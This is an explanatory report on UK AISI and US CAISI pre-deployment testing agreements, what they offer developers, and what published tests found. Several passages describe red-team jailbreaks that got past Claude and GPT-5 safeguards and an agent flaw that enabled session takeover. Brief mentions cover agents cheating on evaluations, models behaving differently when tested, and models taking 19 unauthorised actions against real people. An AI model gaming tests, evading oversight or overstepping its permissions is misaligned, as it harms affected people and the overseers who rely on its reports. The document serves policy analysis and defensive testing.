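# Government pre-deployment testing agreements as an incentive for AI developers to cooperate

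## The two institutes and how a pre-deployment test works

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this for the British government. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, its name from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026), a small office of the Commerce Department, does it. Both test models from frontier developers (companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

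Neither institute can require these companies to take part. The tests depend on testing agreements, which are voluntary written arrangements under which developers give a government institute access to their models. The programme therefore lasts only as long as developers think they benefit from it, and a government that hopes to ask more of them needs to know what those benefits are.

### Why governments test before release, and why they have to ask

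The skills that make a general-purpose model useful to a security engineer or a chemist also make it useful to someone who wants to break into a network or make a poison. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) described a recent UK AISI exercise, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

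Institutes test models before release because afterwards anyone with an account can look for the same weaknesses, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Developers also run their own tests before release, but Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up UK AISI, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." Governments also want the knowledge for themselves. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute was established to gain a deeper understanding of frontier AI risks. The institute's staff pass what they learn to the national security agencies.

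Safety agencies in other industries rarely need a company's permission to test its product. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) makes the comparison with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes into walls before it publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Anyone can buy a car, but an unreleased AI model sits on computers that the developer controls, so no outsider can run it without the developer's permission. A milder form of the problem persists after release, because a company's terms of service can forbid customers to attack the product. Slides from March 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), CAISI's parent agency, list a waiver of those terms among the things that CAISI obtains from its agreements.

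An evaluator needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, but the test cannot start until the model is released. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated one such model, V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. So the companies that the institute now tests helped persuade the government that it needed one. A team was at work by that summer, and its first progress report, dated 7 September 2023, covers 11 weeks. Sunak announced the institute in November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the dated list of posts on the AI Security Institute's website, pre-deployment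 testing began before 5 February 2024. By May of that year the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published a first account of its tests.

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted a focus on risks with security implications, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers tied the institute to their economic plans and argued that AI would bring prosperity only if the state mitigated its risks. The new name probably changed pre-deployment testing little, since the May 2024 account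 already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

In July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lost its functions to other departments, and UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of British government. The move did not change the institute's legal position as a research organisation inside a government department, with no regulatory power. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it says it also develops and tests mitigations.

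The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only the technical staff. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and several of the senior scientists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and its technical standing depends on people continuing to do so.

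### CAISI

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one, and placed it inside NIST. According to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the US institute received its first $10 million in March 2024. AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* (April 2024) commits the two institutes to testing models jointly, sharing model access and exchanging staff. By the end of that year, they had jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

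The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the office's name in June 2025, four months after the British had done the same, and the office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The most recent renaming followed from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By the next day, NIST's long-standing topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of 12 October, calls the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, so the name most likely changed in the fortnight between the order and that story.

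The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and does not affect earlier contracts. If an order of that scope could rename the centre, Congress has presumably not fixed the name in law, and may not have established the centre in law either. Developers that sign with CAISI are dealing with an office that was created by one administration and has been renamed twice by another.

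CAISI's mission has also changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also assess foreign systems, recently the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and are tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. UK AISI has no such duty to industry. CAISI's duty may make American companies more willing to give it access, but could also make a good result from CAISI less convincing to outsiders.

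CAISI has a much smaller budget than UK AISI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and that it lacked a permanent leader. The New York Times had reported the same $10 million in May. UK AISI puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That makes CAISI's budget closer to one-ninth of UK AISI's, but rounding or the exchange rate could explain the difference. The New York Times also reported £360 million of government money for UK AISI, which must cover several years, since it would last more than five at the current rate.

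Both institutes can draw on resources outside their budgets. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISI chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which it can call on specialists from the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Other departments pay for much of the expertise that a developer might want from CAISI, so it does not appear in CAISI's $10 million budget.

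### A test, step by step

A test begins when a developer offers a model that is close to final. The developer decides whether to submit it, when, and to whom. When Anthropic held Mythos back in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. The version that customers will see has safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Evaluators usually want more than this version, because when a model refuses to answer a question about a toxin, they cannot tell whether it knows the answer. Only the developer can make a copy with the safeguards reduced, and developers often supply one so that evaluators can measure what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

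How much else the developer reveals is less clear. UK AISI describes its access to companies' development approaches as privileged, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. Both accounts can be true if developers discuss their general methods but withhold the details of particular models.

The evaluators then measure capability. In cyber tests they set the model to work on practice targets, such as the 32-step network attack, and record how far it gets and how fast. Much of the biological and chemical testing consists of questions. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 expert-written questions on ordinary chemistry that could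 also serve a harmful purpose. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were right about half the time, and the best of them about two-thirds of the time. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale kept the questions private because a model that has seen a test in training will score higher on it than its real ability warrants. CAISI also runs automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, and tests how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own).

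A score can mislead in other ways. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations to score higher, and UK AISI studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who works on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that evaluators who check only the final result can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Reading the full record of a run takes skilled people and time.

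A separate "red team" attacks the safeguards by posing as malicious users and trying to make the protected version of the model give answers it should withhold. UK AISI's red team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The institute then shares its findings with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and report back to the institute. NIST says CAISI's agreements include confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards and evaluation methods. One of the TRAINS taskforce's goals is also to pass findings to the American national security community, and UK AISI shares some of its unpublished research with certain government agencies. The institutes occasionally publish their findings, as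 UK AISI did for Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The last step belongs to the developer alone. It can delay the release, repair the safeguards first, or release the model as it stands. Neither institute can forbid a release under its testing agreements. (Executive Order 14409, a US order of 2026, adds arrangements for models with strong cyber capabilities.)

### What a developer might gain

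Three benefits could explain why companies submit to this testing. First, the developer learns about flaws while it can still fix them quietly, before an attacker or a journalist finds them. Davies says of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." Second, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories know things about attacks and pathogens that an AI company cannot easily hire for. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government brought expertise across different risks, and convening power, to their partnership. Third, a company may gain legitimacy with customers, legislators and the public by letting a government examine its model.

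In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the British government's spokesperson attributed UK AISI's early access to developers' respect for the institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government has an obvious interest in saying so, and such respect is equally consistent with any of the three benefits. It is also consistent with a company expecting little from the tests themselves and signing to stay on good terms with ministers.

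How much a benefit encourages a developer to sign depends on its size and on whether it is exclusive, meaning the developer can get it only by signing. Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI has released for anyone to use, may be very useful to a developer but gives it no reason to sign. A confidential report on the flaws of a company's own unreleased model looks more exclusive, unless a private evaluation firm could write one just as good. Exclusivity matters most for a holdout, a frontier developer that has not signed an agreement its peers have signed. A holdout already has whatever the institutes give away, so only exclusive benefits give it a reason to join and give a government something to withhold.

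## What the agreements and the 2026 US executive order promise each side

The written terms are the obvious place to look for exclusive benefits, but outsiders can read only some of them. The US government has published Executive Order 14409 in full, and the British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI has not published its agreements with developers, so outsiders know about them only from press releases and a few slides. The framework that the White House wrote under the executive order is secret, and the public knows its contents only from people who described them to journalists. Press releases mostly show what the parties were glad to announce, so their wording can't be read as closely as the order's.

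### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that set up a framework for access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the government would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The institute announced at the time that it planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. No public text defines a "major" new model, which probably left the companies some room to decide what to submit.

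In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies with renegotiated deals. Neither the companies nor CAISI have published what changed. The announcements suggest a shift in emphasis from safety research in 2024 to national security and international AI competition in 2026.

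According to the 2026 release, developers give CAISI early access to their models and copies with reduced safeguards, and let it assess the models again after release. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, so signing with one small office can in practice open a company's model to several agencies. NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but that total also includes assessments made after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests could be considerably smaller.

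What developers receive is harder to determine. According to a NIST release, the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and evaluators from across government regularly provide feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. It is unclear from the release whether that feedback goes to the developer, to CAISI, or to both. NIST's March 2026 slides, however, list confidential sharing of results.

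The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which may be the benefit that developers are least able to get elsewhere. There, government evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or attack methods that private testing firms usually have no right to see. But results that depend on this knowledge may also be secret, so a developer without security-cleared staff might learn only that its model has a problem in some broad area.

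The Next Web reported that the agreements have no basis in statute. The public terms do not oblige CAISI to test a model that a developer offers, to finish before the planned launch, or to return its findings by a given date. The unpublished texts may contain such terms, but if they do not, a developer is relying on CAISI's goodwill and on its staff having time.

### The British memoranda

The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, with OpenAI that July and with Google DeepMind in December. All three are on the government's website. They are short, voluntary and not legally binding. They are mostly about the economy, covering AI in public services, investment, computing infrastructure and scientific research, and cooperation with UK AISI is one item among several.

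This mixture makes it hard to tell what a company gains from the testing itself. A developer that signs gets a closer relationship with ministers and with departments that might one day buy its products, although the memoranda do not commit the government to buy anything. A company that values that relationship could sign without caring much about what UK AISI's evaluators find.

The memoranda also do not set out which version of a model UK AISI receives, how long the institute has to test it, or who may see the results. Those details must be in separate arrangements with each company, which the institute has not published. Google DeepMind has described a further research agreement with the institute, under which it shares proprietary models, data and ideas and the two sides write joint reports. This goes beyond testing a finished product and lets the company collaborate with the institute's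 researchers.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers cyber capabilities but not chemical and biological risks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had only to consult NIST's director, through the commerce secretary, and the order does not mention CAISI. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI under one arrangement and with the intelligence and security agencies under another.

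The benchmark measures what a model can do in cyberspace. A model that passes a threshold, which is also secret, becomes a "covered frontier model". The order is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. It directs the departments to determine it together, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. The more immediate problem for developers is having to plan releases without knowing the threshold.

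The framework is supposed to let a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. Only the government can answer, so this is a benefit developers can't get elsewhere, but they need it only because the government classified the threshold. The departments are also to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the government decide how much a company learns about its own model.

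Under the order, a developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a covered model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Many press accounts instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November or later. The government could therefore have access well over 30 days before the general launch, although the developer would set the later dates.

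An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review. Gizmodo reported that Trump put off signing a draft after David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, argued against it. Sacks reportedly said that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might later become mandatory. The shorter window makes taking part less burdensome for developers but gives evaluators less time, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

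In exchange for access, the government accepts "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These address developers' most obvious fears, since a stolen copy of an unreleased model would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign state. However, Section 5(c) says the order creates no right or benefit that anyone could enforce against the United States. If an official leaked a company's secrets, the company could not sue under the order and would have to rely on other protections, such as the federal law that makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, or a nondisclosure agreement if it had signed one.

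The Congressional Research Service raises two further concerns for developers. A participating company may face more probing questions about its model's architecture, its training data and the results of its own red-teaming. And if federal systems hold sensitive details about several companies' models, those systems become more attractive to attackers.

Developers also have a part in choosing the trusted partners. They would "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select them, but the order does not specify who decides when the two sides disagree. Companies have so far been able to choose who sees a model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so a developer with enough willing partners would lose some control. A developer without them could benefit from an introduction to hospitals, banks and utilities that the government already trusts. The order also directs CISA to help agencies, local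 authorities and infrastructure operators get access to covered frontier models. This may lead to sales, but the order does not promise any. The government has published no criteria for trusted partners, and critics such as Liu want it to publish some.

Companies probably welcomed Section 3(c) most. Under it, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This reassurance is narrower than a promise that the government will never require a licence, because it only limits how officials may read that section. A later president could sign a different order within the limits of existing law, and Congress could pass a statute. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment.

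Three days after the order, Trump issued a related memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the national security agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies, which could include joint testing, information-sharing and technical support. Protection from foreign spies could matter more to a developer than any test result. However, the Congressional Research Service's account of the memorandum does not describe this help as conditional on a testing agreement, so the offer may not give developers a reason to sign one.

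### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order does not classify the text, but an official defended keeping it private, saying that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. On 4 August, officials reviewed the text with a group of companies at the White House. Axios later reported that attendees could not scan or photograph it, and that companies were essentially working from memory. Without a copy of the terms, companies would find it hard to hold the government to them.

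Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the briefing, reported leaked details of the order's framework. It applies only to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those criteria. Companies heard that they should submit models close to release rather than early versions, and that officials from several parts of the administration would review them. Submitting late versions suits a developer that wants to keep its research private, but a flaw found a few weeks before launch is more expensive to fix than one found during training.

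Under the leaked security terms, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. It is not clear whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thought the limit seemed to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, a company that relies on its newest model for its own research would be hampered for up to a month. If the limit applies to government employees, it protects the developer. Only the unpublished text can settle which reading is right.

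Accounts also differ on who joined. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the proposed arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the companies "may choose" to take part, while the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed the same five firms and Microsoft as taking part. Most likely, the companies accepted the arrangement in principle but signed nothing in public, so counting all six as having committed to submit their models would be a mistake.

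The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it, and no report of its release had appeared by early December. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act. The request also covers the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 1 September, the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other federal bodies. It told the court that the office had replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Semafor reported in September that a coalition was asking the White House to publish the text.

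The framework is separate from the White House accord on AI, another voluntary commitment of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the signers present at a meeting on 3 December. These companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Under the accord, the companies answer to auditors they hire themselves, and the reported commitments do not include giving the government a model to test.

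### What no document gives

None of the published texts, press releases or leaks contains an approval. CAISI and UK AISI can report what they found, but they cannot certify that a model is safe to release, and a company that advertised a completed test as a government endorsement would be overstating what it had received. Some people still expect testing to work like approval in practice. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will move towards models they regard as "government-approved", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". If they are right, developers inside the framework gain a benefit that the government never formally offered.

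Developers also get no safe harbour, meaning a rule that would shield them from liability if they submitted their models. Section 5(c) of the order rules out any enforceable benefit, and section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, with no exception for companies that cooperate. The unpublished agreements might divide responsibility between the developer and the institute when a test goes wrong. In August 2026, as Nolan notes, UK AISI disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations. But an agreement between a company and a government office could not normally take away a harmed third party's rights.

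CAISI has no duty to publish its test results. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. Not publishing helps a developer whose model did badly but disappoints one whose model did well, because the public can hear the result only from the company.

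Companies also do not have to tell the public or the government when something goes wrong before release. Axios found no process for public incident reporting in the August framework, whereas the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. On 16 October, the US agencies CAISI, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their operators' controls. These include sharing information about such incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

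No document obliges a developer to delay a release because of what a test found, although the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that reviews could shape how and when models reach the public. The October practices advise going ahead with training or deployment only if the company's own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The government can still stop a developer by other means. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A testing agreement offers no published protection against such an instruction.

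### Whether a test helps to meet other legal duties

A government test would be worth more to a developer if it also fulfilled one of the developer's existing duties. The European Union comes closest to offering this. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test them, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

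This duty requires a skilled and independent evaluator, whether public or private, so a test by UK AISI or CAISI could probably count. It would not cover all four risks the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber. CAISI's agreements also cover biology and chemistry, but a developer would still need someone else to examine manipulation.

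Confidentiality causes a second difficulty. A signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report on its model that explains its choice of external evaluator and includes any reports the evaluator has made available, as far as confidentiality allows. A developer could name CAISI as its evaluator, but if CAISI's findings were classified, the developer could not attach them and European regulators would have little to assess. UK AISI's unclassified findings would be easier to use, if the institute agreed to share them.

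California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A company can cite a government test there to its credit, but one that used no outside evaluator could comply by saying so. The law does not reduce any other duty for companies that have taken a government test.

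The legal credit is therefore modest, and a developer could earn the same credit in the EU or California by using a competent private evaluator. Only a government can supply the benefits that depend on secret information or official decisions, and the documents commit governments to these only loosely.

| Benefit to the developer | Document | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an unreleased model | CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary; full texts unpublished |
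| Testing with classified knowledge | CAISI agreements, 2026 | Known from a press release; no public duty to share the results |
| Research cooperation and closer ties with government | UK memoranda, 2025 | Published; not legally binding |
| An answer on whether a model is covered | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) | Agencies must design the process; developers cannot enforce it |
| Results of the classified cyber assessment | Executive Order 14409, section 3(a) | At the government's discretion |
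| Confidentiality and protection of intellectual property | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) | Not enforceable under the order; other federal law may apply |
| A say in choosing trusted partners | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) | Shared with the government; no published criteria |
| No licence requirement created by the order | Executive Order 14409, section 3(c) | Limits that section only; a new order or law could change it |
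| Secure storage and access logs | August 2026 framework | Voluntary; known only from leaks |
| Credit towards external evaluation | EU Code of Practice | Possible, not automatic; private evaluators can also qualify |
| Evidence for a published risk report | California's 2025 act | The company must disclose any outside evaluation, but need not have one |

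## What the tests found and what developers changed

The documents commit governments so loosely that the tests themselves are better evidence of how much testing benefits a developer. A finding helps most when the developer's own staff had missed the problem and there is still time to change the model, the safeguards or the release date. The institutes' 2025 work on safeguards comes closest to meeting both conditions. Most of their other published tests measured abilities the developer already knew about, or led to no change visible to outsiders.

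### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its US counterpart. In the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum inferred from what Anthropic did not say that the institute had received only shallow access. An evaluator with shallow access can miss a dangerous ability that users later find after months of experimenting.

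That autumn US AISI (renamed CAISI in 2025) and UK AISI together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards.

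The institutes had limited time with each model and used part of it to prepare their tests. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that staff ran a trial set of tasks and corrected faults in their own prompts and software before running the full set. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a patient user could get from the model. With o1, they also had to work around faults in how the model used software tools, and they warned that a version without those faults might do better.

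The scores below are for the new model, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: "apprentice" cyber tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
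| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model performed very differently from those already on sale. Claude fell short by one challenge out of 40 on CAISI's cyber challenges. The only clear advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

The scores of the comparison models also changed between the two reports, even though the models were the same. The institutes compared o1 with the four models they had tested in the Claude exercise, including the upgraded Claude. Claude averaged 57% at improving machine-learning models in the November report, while the best of the four scored only 49% in December. On UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, none of the four scored above 36% in November, but one scored 46% in December. The institutes had presumably changed their software, their tasks or the number of attempts. A developer that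 saw a ten-point gap between its model and a rival's could not have known how much of it came from a difference between the models.

CAISI tested biology with multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. Claude mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it bioinformatics software. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models and published none of the results.

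The finding on safeguards was the most worrying. CAISI attacked Claude with publicly known jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and most of them worked. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Anthropic's staff must therefore have known that public jailbreaks were a problem, although UK AISI's private ones may have been new to them.

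The institutes gave both companies their findings before release, and as far as outsiders can tell, both companies released on schedule. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, mentioned the government evaluations but left out the results. Customers could not read the results until 13 days after o1's launch and four weeks after Claude's. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe to release.

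### Repairs to safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes worked more like a security firm with a client. They looked for weaknesses, reported them, and tested again after the developer had tried to fix them.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates websites and software for its user, produced the most specific result. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand the system. After the product's release in July, the team attacked it and found two security vulnerabilities that were new to OpenAI. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but later built a demonstration that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the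 problem within one business day of hearing about it.

This is the clearest published case of an institute finding something serious that a developer had missed. The product was already available to customers, so this was not pre-deployment testing in the strict sense. Early access probably sped up the discovery, but it didn't prevent the exposure.

UK AISI started working with OpenAI further ahead of launch. From May 2025, it tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in July and August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without certain protections, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts, which would have interrupted the work. The two teams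 met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers in response to their findings.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, the smaller models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. By the end of the summer, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on a wide range of harmful requests. But finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI expects it would have banned real attackers before they succeeded. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

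Some of these flaws were probably less dangerous than the number of reports suggests, because the testers had inside information and privileges that criminals lack. UK AISI was also one of several testers. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of work across three other internal and external campaigns, and VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, a private group, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. UK AISI's reports probably improved the safeguards, but nobody has published which tester's work led to which improvement.

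Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* on 12 September 2025, the same day OpenAI published its account. Anthropic said it gave both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block jailbreaks, for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers used models ranging from unprotected to fully protected and could see the classifiers' scores while testing. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily at critical times.

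The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of them directly. In another case, it decided that patching a single universal jailbreak would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. This is the largest repair that either company has attributed to a government test. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences. It did not say how many flaws the testers found, how long the repairs took, or which flaws its own staff already knew about. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* called the vulnerabilities "previously undiscovered", which fits OpenAI's account better than Anthropic's.

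Both companies had an interest in describing the work as a success. UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Still, a company gains little by inventing a flaw that could have let a stranger take over its customers' sessions. The accounts are probably reliable about the flaws and the repairs, but less so about how much safer the products became.

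OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can produce more value than a single evaluation before launch, and Anthropic found that testers uncover more complex flaws when they stay longer. If they are right, an institute can help a developer most by having a few skilled people work with it for months. That is much harder to provide to every company than a short test before each release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

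In the spring of 2026, UK AISI mainly published work on cyber capabilities. It tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete expert-level tasks of this kind. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

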